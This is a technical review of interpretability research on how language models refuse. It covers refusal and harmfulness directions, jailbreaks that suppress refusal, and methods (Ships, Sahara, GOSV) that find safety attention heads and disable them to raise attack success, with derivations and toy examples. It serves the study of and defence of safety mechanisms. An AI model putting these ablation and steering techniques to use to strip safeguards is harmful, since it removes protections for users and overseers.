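Models refuse for many reasons, and the refusal direction might differ by reason. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 categories. Some cover harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a person, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The team computed a direction for each category as the difference in means between its prompts and harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, two such directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

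Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. The team used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model wrongly answered half of those it should refuse and wrongly refused half of those it should answer. Across the directions, steering made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences, but in Llama-3 8B, where the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect, the two rates still rose together, to 65% and 70%. The style of refusal did depend on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals stressing that the model isn't human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

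A single shared decision would produce this result. Suppose a model refuses whenever w·x, the projection of its activation x onto some direction w, exceeds a threshold. Adding αr to every activation raises w·x by the same amount, α(w·r), for every prompt. The prompts keep their order, so as α grows they cross the threshold in the same sequence whatever r is, which makes the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal the same too. This test therefore can't detect differences in how the model arrives at w·x.

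Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Ablating a single category's direction reversed between 0% and 14% of all refusals in Gemma, and between 14% and 39% in Llama. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama, which suggests that the categories share a component. Ablating Gemma's main safety direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse.

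The team looked for the shared component with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active across the categories, while many others were specific to one or a few. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of largely the same features.

### Refusals from lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, another asks about something real but sensitive, and each has a near-identical counterpart that the model can answer. For each kind of refusal, subtracting the counterparts' average activation from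 that of the original prompts gives a direction and cancels much of the effect of topic and phrasing.

In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, which lies along the line midway between the two and has length 0.92–0.95, and a perpendicular remainder of length 0.32–0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they add no new information, although Son and colleagues take them as evidence that the shared part dominates. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the shared part has length √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.92 when c is 0.70 and would still be 0.71 if the directions were perpendicular.

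In their more informative transfer test, a classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their counterparts was right 80–86% of the time on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The signals specific to each kind separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In one matched pair of prompts, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals made the model cite a lack of information, while adding the part specific to safety refusals made it cite safety.

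*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found much less overlap. The team extracted directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests from Qwen3-4B. At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosine similarities were only 0.09 to 0.19. Two random directions in the model's 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably not chance. The overlap still affected behaviour. When asked who plays a film character who doesn't exist, the model at first said it was unsure, but after the team subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it invented an actress.

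The gap between 0.19 and 0.79 probably comes largely from the prompts. Son and colleagues used the same templates for both kinds of refusal, and some of their knowledge questions, such as how to find a person's phone number, may raise safety concerns even when the person is fictional. Itai and colleagues drew their questions and harmful instructions from unrelated datasets. They also compared directions from different layers.

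The direction found also depends on the extraction method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a linear classifier to find a direction for admitting ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B, which the paper distinguishes from the safety-refusal direction. This direction raised the probability of hedged openings that begin with "as". The difference in means gave another direction, which also reflected the topics of the questions. Low similarity between two published "refusal directions" may therefore reflect how researchers extracted them as much as how the model works.

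### Recognising harm without refusing

The other challenge to the single-direction view is that comparing harmful with harmless prompts mixes the model's recognition that a request is harmful with its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by reading activations at different tokens. They had noticed that refusals depend heavily on the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that the refusal forms there. So they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

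Typical prompts can't distinguish recognising harm from refusing, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The model's mistakes are more informative. At the instruction's last token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the prompt's last token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that it answered resembled a harmless one.

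Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the instruction's last token. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Since the two directions come from different tokens, this alone doesn't prove that they have different functions. Refusal rates don't prove it either, because adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests.

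They therefore devised a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They gave the model a request and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. A model that recognises harm should answer "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should produce "No".

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
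|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction causes refusals without changing that judgement. Their evidence on the harmfulness direction is strong, because adding that direction makes the model output "Certainly", which a general push towards refusing would not do.

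The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm is weaker. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word, so steering the model towards refusal would produce it whatever the model's judgement. This effect appears with harmful requests, where the same steering turns a correct "Certainly" into "No".

A reader commenting on an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* argued that the steered model hadn't really refused, because answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name for something fairly shallow that elicits words of refusal. They said that if the question didn't force a choice between two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

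Arditi and colleagues' direction may blend harmfulness with refusal, which could explain why it already distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in base models, where refusal is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do. Some of the variety among the 11 categories could therefore reflect what the requests were about rather than how the model refuses them.

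### Harm signals when refusal fails

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, an attack could suppress refusal while leaving recognition intact. Zhao and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The refusal signal dropped, but the activations at the instruction's last token still resembled those of harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Other attacks may work differently. *HARC* (2026), which also separates the two directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its answer. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that, across 18 languages, harm can often still be read from the activations where models fail to refuse.

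Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered in disguised form. About 10,000 disguised requests yielded only 378 such cases for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. They measured how strongly attention heads in the middle layers were active along the refusal direction, ignoring the sign. When an attack succeeded, this activity averaged 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3.

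These figures are hard to interpret because a head that pushes strongly against refusal also counts as active when the sign is ignored. The team also used the ordinary difference in means, which may blend harmfulness with refusal, so the result doesn't directly confirm that the two are separate.

Yin and colleagues built a harm detector that reads a model's internal activations, and its results are better evidence that information about harm survives an attack. On one collection of attack prompts, the detector scored 0.98 for Gemma-2B, where 1 is perfect. The model's own refusals, scored as if they were a harm detector, got 0.27. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify most of these requests as harmful, though the model may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

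### How many dimensions control refusal

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions it takes to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number, after which control should level off.

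They took 200 pairs of contrasting examples, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and extracted one, two, three or five directions from the differences. They then added these directions or ablated them together. They counted a steered answer as a success only if it was coherent, so gibberish did not count as having stopped refusing.

For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and more directions added almost nothing. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues.

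Wang and colleagues also extracted directions in three ways and report that distinct directions gave comparable control. The first method averages the differences. The second, singular value decomposition, finds the direction along which the differences are largest overall, which is often close to the average. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average and then finds how the pairs vary around it. All three worked in Qwen, but only the first two worked in Llama. The Qwen result is therefore evidence for more than one direction, while the two successful directions in Llama may be nearly the same.

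The results were very different for general refusals, where an instruction told the model to refuse every request, however harmless. Even five dimensions were not enough to control this behaviour. Ablation left the refusals in place in Llama and made the answers less coherent in Qwen. Ablating the directions for safety refusals also had little effect on general refusals.

Wang and colleagues infer that general refusal has a richer geometry. They may be right, but their experiment shows only that the particular directions they tested do not capture it. They took the safety directions from prompts alone, before the model had begun an answer, and the general ones from prompts with a finished answer attached. The general directions may therefore capture the text of a refusal rather than what leads to it. A model told to refuse everything is also following an instruction, so an intervention to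 stop it would have to make it disregard that instruction, which is a different task from removing a reaction to harmful content.

### Why one direction can suffice when many exist

One direction suffices if changing it alone controls refusal, but other directions might also work. A two-dimensional example shows how a single decision can produce a cone of working directions.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection of its activation onto w = (0.71, 0.71) exceeds 2. A harmful prompt with activation (2, 2) has a projection of about 2.8, so the model refuses it. Ablating w lowers the projection to 0 and stops the refusal. Ablating b₁ = (1, 0) also stops it, because the activation becomes (0, 2) and the projection falls to about 1.4. Ablating b₂ = (0, 1), or any direction between b₁ and b₂, stops it too. Adding b₁ can likewise cause a refusal. A harmless prompt with activation (1, 1)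 has a projection of about 1.4. Adding twice b₁ changes the activation to (3, 1) and raises the projection to about 2.8, so the model refuses.

In this example, b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and each controls refusal, yet there is only one decision. The example also suggests why cones with more dimensions work less well. Ablating one of two basis vectors removes half of the projection onto w, but ablating one of five in a cone centred on w would remove only a fifth.

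Many directions can also work because refusal takes several steps. If a model must first recognise harm and then turn that recognition into a refusal, blocking either step prevents the refusal. The harmfulness and refusal directions of Zhao and colleagues would fit together in this way, and each would pass a test of necessity.

Representationally independent directions could feed one refusal decision or several. In the example, b₁ and b₂ could carry separate signals that don't affect each other but feed the same decision. Ablating both would then suppress more refusals than ablating one, as happens in Gemma 2 2B. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but their evidence supports the weaker claim that several separable signals contribute to it. The near-identical trade-offs across 11 categories, and the success of a direction computed from all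 of them, suggest that these signals feed a shared decision. The results do rule out the strong form of the single-direction view, that no other direction controls refusal.

### Reasoning models

Some models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can contribute to refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refuses. Steering along one direction made the model comply with 39% of them when it kept its original reasoning, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. When the model was given this new reasoning without any steering, it still complied with 48%.

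A likely explanation is that the model's attention heads attend to its written reasoning as it writes the answer, so arguments for refusing can restore a signal that steering has reduced. That would be a second route to refusal, through text, rather than a second direction. The experiment covers only one model, and its automatic judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 answers.

The model resisted steering only when its reasoning had been written before the steering was applied. When it wrote new reasoning under steering, one direction worked about as well as it does in ordinary chat models. Itai and colleagues' results fit this. They steered Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off, and the effects across layers were almost the same in both modes, with correlations of 0.94 for questions the model should decline and 0.93 for questions it should answer.

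## Finding safety heads by removing them one at a time

Many attention heads and MLPs write to the residual stream, so finding a refusal direction there doesn't show which of them produce the refusal. One way to find out is to remove each component on its own and measure how much the model changes. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this with attention heads and concludes that a few matter far more for refusal than the rest.

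### The Safety Head Important Score

The team's measure, the Safety Head Important Score or Ships, compares the model's predictions with and without a head:

Ships(q, h) = D(P ‖ Q)

P is the model's probability distribution over the next token after a harmful request q, and Q is the same distribution with head h removed. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

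D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under P.

Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the intact model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If removing a head changes both to 0.5, the head's KL divergence score is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A removal that raises "Sorry" to 0.999 also scores about 0.37, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, not whether the change favours refusing or complying.

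Zhou and colleagues assume that any departure from the usual refusal is a step towards complying. This is reasonable for a model that is almost certain to refuse, since it can hardly become more certain. However, removing a head can also score highly if it makes the model produce nonsense, so a high score has to be checked against the model's actual answers.

Ships takes less computing time than methods that generate full answers because it needs only the next token's probabilities. The team put the time at 6 GPU hours, compared with about 850 for the other methods.

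### Flattening and shrinking a head

An attention head first assigns a weight to each token and then writes a mixture of the tokens' information. Zhou and colleagues disabled one of these two steps at a time.

Multiplying the matrix that produces a head's queries by a number close to zero flattens the head's attention. At each token, the head then gives equal weight to all the tokens up to that point, so at the fifth token each of the five gets a weight of 1/5. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a plain average over the text so far.

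Multiplying an attention head's value matrix by a number close to zero leaves its attention weights unchanged. The head's output shrinks to almost nothing, so the effect is nearly the same as zero ablation.

### Attack success after removing one head

For each harmful request, the team flattened the head with the highest Ships score and let the model answer. Averaged over three sets of requests, the attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on Llama-2. One head makes up about 0.006% of the parameters, while some earlier methods changed about 5% to get similar results. These results are from 2024, and both models are now old.

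The chosen head could differ between requests, so 64% is not the effect of losing one particular head. The team also used a plain query-and-answer layout instead of Llama-2's chat template. With the official template and a short system prompt, the intact model answered no harmful requests, and flattening raised attack success to just over 30%. The team judged answers by checking them for listed refusal phrases, and also counted very short or repetitive answers as failures. The list included ordinary words such as "However" and "illegal", so this method probably missed some harmful answers as well as accepting some harmless ones.

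A separate test is better evidence that particular heads matter. The team flattened each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn and measured attack success each time. Flattening most heads made almost no difference, and the few that mattered were the same on two sets of requests. Head 26 in layer 2 mattered most.

### Scoring heads across a dataset

Zhou and colleagues extended Ships to whole datasets to find heads that matter for harmful requests in general. They stacked the last layer's activations for all the harmful requests into one matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that account for most of the matrix. These main patterns span a subspace. They computed this subspace with and without a head and measured how far removing the head turned it.

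Principal angles measure this turn. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already found. For example, two planes that share a line and tilt 30° apart around it have principal angles of 0° and 30°. The dataset-level score is the sum of these angles, which is 30° in this example. A head scores zero if removing it leaves the subspace unchanged. Like the original Ships, this score measures any change, including damage unrelated to refusal.

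The Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm, or Sahara, uses the score to build a group of heads:

1. Start with an empty group.
2. Try adding each remaining head, and score the model with the whole enlarged group removed.
3. Keep the head that gives the highest score, and repeat until the group reaches its target size, usually no more than five.

In Llama-2, flattening the first head that Sahara selected raised attack success by 63 percentage points on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests. Flattening three heads raised it by 72 points, and flattening five raised it by 66. Success fell after the third head because the model began to produce nonsense, which the judge counted as failure. The effect was much smaller in Vicuna, where flattening one head added 13 points on the same requests.

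The highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna largely overlapped, which suggests that their role comes from the shared base model. When the team put the base model's attention weights into Llama-2-7b-chat, the chat model still refused almost as reliably. The heads may gather information that the base model could already extract, and safety training may mainly change how the rest of the network uses it. Weng and colleagues' results also suggest this.

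### Why flattening has the larger effect

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of removal added to attack success in Llama-2, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| How the team chose the heads | Requests | Flattening | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole dataset | MaliciousInstruct | +68 | +2 |
| For the whole dataset | JailbreakBench | +63 | 0 |
| For each request | MaliciousInstruct | +46 | +22 |
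| For each request | JailbreakBench | +50 | +30 |

Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads work by picking out the harmful part of a request. A head that averages over all the tokens can no longer do this. They also found that the ten heads that scored highest under flattening barely overlapped with the ten that scored highest under shrinking.

A flattened head still adds a vector to the residual stream, and refusal could fail because later layers have rarely received one like it, rather than because the head's usual output is missing. If refusal depended on the output of a few fixed heads, shrinking that output should also stop it, but at the dataset level it doesn't. The experiment therefore shows that a malfunctioning head can stop refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusal needs that head. The results for heads chosen per request support the team's view better, since shrinking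 had a clear effect there.

Zeroing heads has also had little effect in several newer models. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, zeroed up to 20 heads in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals turned into an answer. But they chose the heads that attend most to the system prompt, which may not be the ones that detect a harmful request. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, zeroed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B separately, and none of these removals lowered the refusal rate. Removing attention more broadly sometimes eliminated the refusal phrases, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

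These results agree with what Zhou and colleagues found for shrinking, but they don't show whether flattening would work on the same models. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied heads that help one kind of jailbreak succeed. Zeroing those heads lowered the jailbreak's success by only 4 to 13 points. They cite Zhou and colleagues' comparison when discussing why plain zeroing is not enough.

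### Different scores find different heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, also score heads singly, but by the size of each head's projection onto the refusal direction. In Llama-2 the heads that consistently ranked near the top were in layers 12 and 16, far from head 26 in layer 2. Removing the top 50 heads made Llama-3-8B write a fluent harmful answer in the team's example, so silencing heads can work if enough of the right ones are removed. (The team also trained models to spread safety over more heads.)

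The two scores may disagree because a projection measures only a head's own output, while Ships measures the head's whole effect on the next token, including any effect through later layers. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) found a "gate" head that triggers refusal in three newer models, along with later heads that amplify the signal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate accounted for less than 1% of the direct contributions to the output, so a score based on direct contributions could easily miss it. Head 26 in layer 2 might play a similar part in Llama-2, but its early position is only weak evidence for that.

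### When either of two heads is enough

All these scores can fail when heads duplicate each other's work, as in the earlier example of a model that refuses if either head A or head B is active. Let a and b be 1 when the respective head is working and 0 when it isn't. Then

refusal = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With both heads working, refusal is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. With one removed, it is 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. Only with both removed does it become 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.

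The example also includes heads C and D, which have nothing to do with refusal but slightly affect the wording of the reply. The scores in this table are invented.

| Heads removed | Does the model refuse? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0 |
| C | Yes | 0.05 |
| D | Yes | 0.03 |
| A and C | Yes | 0.05 |
| B and C | Yes | 0.05 |
| C and D | Yes | 0.08 |
| A and B | No | 3 |

When heads are scored one at a time, A and B, the two that control refusal, rank last. A greedy search does no better. It picks C first because C has the highest score, 0.05. In the second round, adding A or B to C leaves the score at 0.05, while adding D raises it to 0.08, so the search picks D. In a network with a thousand other heads, the search can fill all five places with heads like C and D and never test A and B together.

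The formula comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which tested it in a toy transformer with two heads. The paper's automated search goes through connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal hardly changes the output. It recovered only one of the two heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that methods that remove parts from a working model cannot fully recover pairs in which either part is enough to produce the behaviour. Methods that restore parts to a disrupted model can, because restoring either part brings the behaviour back, but they cannot fully recover pairs in which both parts are necessary.

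Real models have this kind of redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone. The right completion is "Mary". Simultaneously removing all the main heads that supply the name reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by only 5%, because other heads took over.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how hard these backup heads are to detect. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A ranking based on single removals separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team removed the main heads and then measured how much each remaining head's effect had grown, the score rose to 0.941. They also prove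 that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score that, like Ships, examines heads one at a time in the intact model. They did not test refusal, and their method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

### What Sahara can and cannot find

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy may make some safety heads look unimportant. Sahara partly addresses this by scoring every remaining head again after each choice. If one of two redundant heads enters the group for any reason, the other's score jumps in the next round and the search finds both. Complete redundancy may also be rare. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups usually make up only part of the loss, so removing the main head alone often still has a detectable effect. Sahara could then choose that head first and its backup second.

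The search still fails if removing either head alone has less effect than removing some unrelated head. In a network of 1,024 heads there are 523,776 possible pairs, and Sahara tests only the 1,023 that include its first choice. Larger groups are harder to find. If any one of three heads is enough for refusal, the search has to choose two of them before removing the third has any effect. Testing every group of three would avoid this, but there are about 178 million such groups.

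Sahara's results don't show how much it missed. Removing three heads instead of one raised attack success on MaliciousInstruct by only 9 points, which could mean that few other heads matter or that the others compensate for each other. Chu and colleagues argue that greedy methods wrongly treat heads as independent. This criticism applies more to Ships than to Sahara, but their joint search over all heads achieved much higher attack success than Ships in all four models they tested.

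## Finding safety heads together: the GOSV method

A search that scores heads one at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other. Researchers could instead change many heads at once and see which combinations stop the refusals, but a model with 1,024 heads has 2^1,024 possible sets, too many to test. Global Optimization for Safety Vector Extraction (GOSV), which Chu and colleagues published in January 2026, tests a sample of them. It draws random sets of heads, replaces their outputs, and measures how close the model comes to complying with a harmful request. It then shifts its sampling towards heads from the sets that brought the model closer to complying.

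GOSV is mainly an attribution method, meant to identify the heads responsible for refusal, but the same replacements also work as a white-box attack. Its parts come from research on how models learn a task from a few examples.

### Function vectors

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model will usually continue with "small", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for an activation that represents the task. They averaged the activations at the last token of many such prompts, then added the average to the model's activations on a prompt containing only a new word. In GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters, this produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time.

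To find out which heads supply this information, the team computed each head's mean output ā over the prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer revealed the task, and replaced one head's output with its mean. The head's score was the rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over many prompts and tasks:

score = P(right answer, with the head's output set to ā) − P(right answer)

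Todd and colleagues summed the mean outputs of the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads, the ones that did most to restore the task, and called the result a function vector. Adding it to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the average activation of a whole layer raised it to only 9.5%. With the vector for opposites added, GPT-J also completed ordinary sentences such as "The word 'x' means" with the opposite of x in 46–68% of cases, compared with less than 3% without the vector.

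Chu and colleagues took from this work the practice of replacing head outputs at the last token and the hypothesis that heads carry safe behaviour in the way they carry a task. They did not keep Todd and colleagues' scoring, which restores one head at a time and so can miss heads that have an effect only in combination. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies function vectors to relations between objects in pictures, has the same limitation because it also scores each head separately.

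### Visual task vectors

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) replaced this scoring with a search over sets of heads. They studied MAE-VQGAN, an image model that receives a picture, a changed version of it, and a new picture, then makes the same change to the new picture. The model has 512 heads and so 2^512 possible sets. The team assigned a probability to each place where they might replace an output. They randomly chose places using these probabilities, replaced the outputs there with their averages for the task, and adjusted the probabilities according to how well the model did without seeing an example.

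The table compares ways of choosing the places on two tasks, separating an object from its background and colouring a grey picture.

| How the team chose the places | Overlap with the correct outline (higher is better) | Colouring error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement, example shown | 0.338 | 0.618 |
| At random | 0.170 | 3.025 |
| Scored one at a time | 0.230 | 0.895 |
| Iterative greedy search | 0.320 | 0.555 |
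| Search over sets | 0.353 | 0.453 |

The search over sets did better than the unmodified model given an example to follow, while choosing the places with the best individual scores did worse. This is good evidence that individual scores poorly predict the effect of a set of replacements. It is weaker evidence against greedy searches, since one greedy search achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from the search over sets.

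Hojel and colleagues also tried their method on language tasks in Llama-2 7B. Without examples, the model named the capital of a given country 4.7% of the time. A function vector raised this to 82.5%, and the search over sets to 95.2%, about the same as showing the model ten examples. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2024) adapted the search to models that take both pictures and text.

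### What GOSV optimises

GOSV applies this search to refusal. Each head i has an adjustable number θᵢ, which the logistic function turns into a selection probability between 0 and 1:

σ(θᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵢ))

Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each have 1,024 of these probabilities, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers of 28 heads, has 784. In each round, the search draws a mask m with one entry per head. Each entry mᵢ is 1 with probability σ(θᵢ) and 0 otherwise. The search then replaces the output of every head whose entry is 1 and runs the model on a harmful request to get its answer.

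The search then compares the answer with a reference answer that complies with the request. A separate model turns each text into a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The loss is

L = 1 − cosine similarity(answer, reference)

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and around 1 when the texts are unrelated.

This loss avoids a weakness of Zhou and colleagues' Ships score, which can rank a head highly because removing it breaks the model. GOSV scores the whole answer and favours changes towards compliance, so gibberish should get a high loss. But similarity in meaning is a rough measure of compliance, because a refusal usually mentions the topic of the request and may partly resemble the reference answer. Chu and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier instead for the success rates they report.

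GOSV either replaces a head's output completely or leaves it alone. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) allowed intermediate settings in a related method for transferring tasks, and the learned values were mostly close to 0 or 1. An all-or-nothing choice may therefore lose little, at least for tasks like those.

### Estimating the gradient

To improve the probabilities, the search has to know how the loss changes with each θᵢ. It can't calculate this from a single run, because once the mask is fixed, a small change in θᵢ has no effect on the answer. The expected loss over all possible masks does change smoothly with θᵢ, however:

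J(θ) = Σ P(m) L(m)

The sum runs over every mask m, and P(m) is the probability of drawing it. Only P(m) depends on θ, so

∂J/∂θᵢ = Σ L(m) ∂P(m)/∂θᵢ

The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so we can replace ∂P(m)/∂θᵢ with P(m) ∂log P(m)/∂θᵢ. This makes the sum an average weighted by probability:

∂J/∂θᵢ = E[L(m) ∂log P(m)/∂θᵢ]

Here E is the average over masks drawn from P. A search can estimate this average from a modest number of samples, without evaluating all 2^1,024 masks.

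It remains to find the derivative of log P(m). The search draws each head's entry independently, so

log P(m) = Σ [mᵢ log σ(θᵢ) + (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − σ(θᵢ))]

where the sum now runs over the heads. The derivative of log σ(θᵢ) is 1 − σ(θᵢ), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(θᵢ)) is −σ(θᵢ). Therefore

∂log P(m)/∂θᵢ = mᵢ(1 − σ(θᵢ)) − (1 − mᵢ)σ(θᵢ) = mᵢ − σ(θᵢ)

and the gradient is

∂J/∂θᵢ = E[L(m)(mᵢ − σ(θᵢ))]

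The factor mᵢ − σ(θᵢ) is positive if the mask includes head i and negative if it doesn't. If masks that include the head tend to have lower losses than masks that omit it, the average is negative, so a step against the gradient makes the head more likely to be chosen.

Williams (1992) named this method REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and derived the same factor for artificial neurons that switch on and off at random. He proved that, on average, the updates move in a direction that improves the expected reward. The search can still miss the best set of heads, because it can settle on a set that no small change in the probabilities would improve.

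### One update with three heads

Suppose a model has three heads, each with θ = 0 and so a selection probability of 0.5. The search draws two masks. The first replaces heads 1 and 3 and gives a loss of 0.2, and the second replaces only head 2 and gives a loss of 0.8.

| Mask m | Loss L | m − σ(θ) | L × (m − σ(θ)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4) |
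| Average | | | (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15) |

The search moves θ against the gradient. With a step size of 1, θ becomes (0.15, −0.15, 0.15), and the selection probabilities become about 0.54, 0.46 and 0.54. Heads 1 and 3 are now slightly more likely to be chosen, and head 2 slightly less.

On its own, the mask (1, 0, 1) would have moved the probabilities in the wrong direction, even though it has the lower loss. Its row in the table is positive for heads 1 and 3, so a step against it would make them less likely. The loss is positive even for good masks, so every sampled mask lowers the probability of drawing the same mask again. The update goes in the right direction only because the worse mask contributes more to it.

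Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every loss reduces this problem. With b = 0.5, the losses become −0.3 and 0.3, and both masks give (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15). The average is unchanged, but each sample now points in the right direction.

A fixed baseline b doesn't bias the estimate, because mᵢ equals σ(θᵢ) on average and so b(mᵢ − σ(θᵢ)) is zero on average. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) gives a short general proof, based on the fact that probabilities add up to 1. It also shows that the choice of b affects how much the estimates vary, and that the best constant baseline in certain long-running problems is the average reward.

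GOSV's published algorithm relies on averaging over several masks. It has no baseline, which probably makes the search noisier than it needs to be. Each mask's loss depends on all 1,024 heads, so the search needs many masks to isolate the effect of a single head.

### How the search finds redundant heads

Sampling whole sets of heads can find safety heads that scoring heads one at a time misses. In the earlier example, the model refuses if either head A or head B is active, so each scores zero individually.

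Now let the search remove A with probability p_A and B with probability p_B, and let the loss be 0 if the model complies and 1 if it refuses. The model complies only if both heads are missing, so the expected loss is 1 − p_A p_B. Its derivative with respect to θ_A is

−p_B × p_A(1 − p_A)

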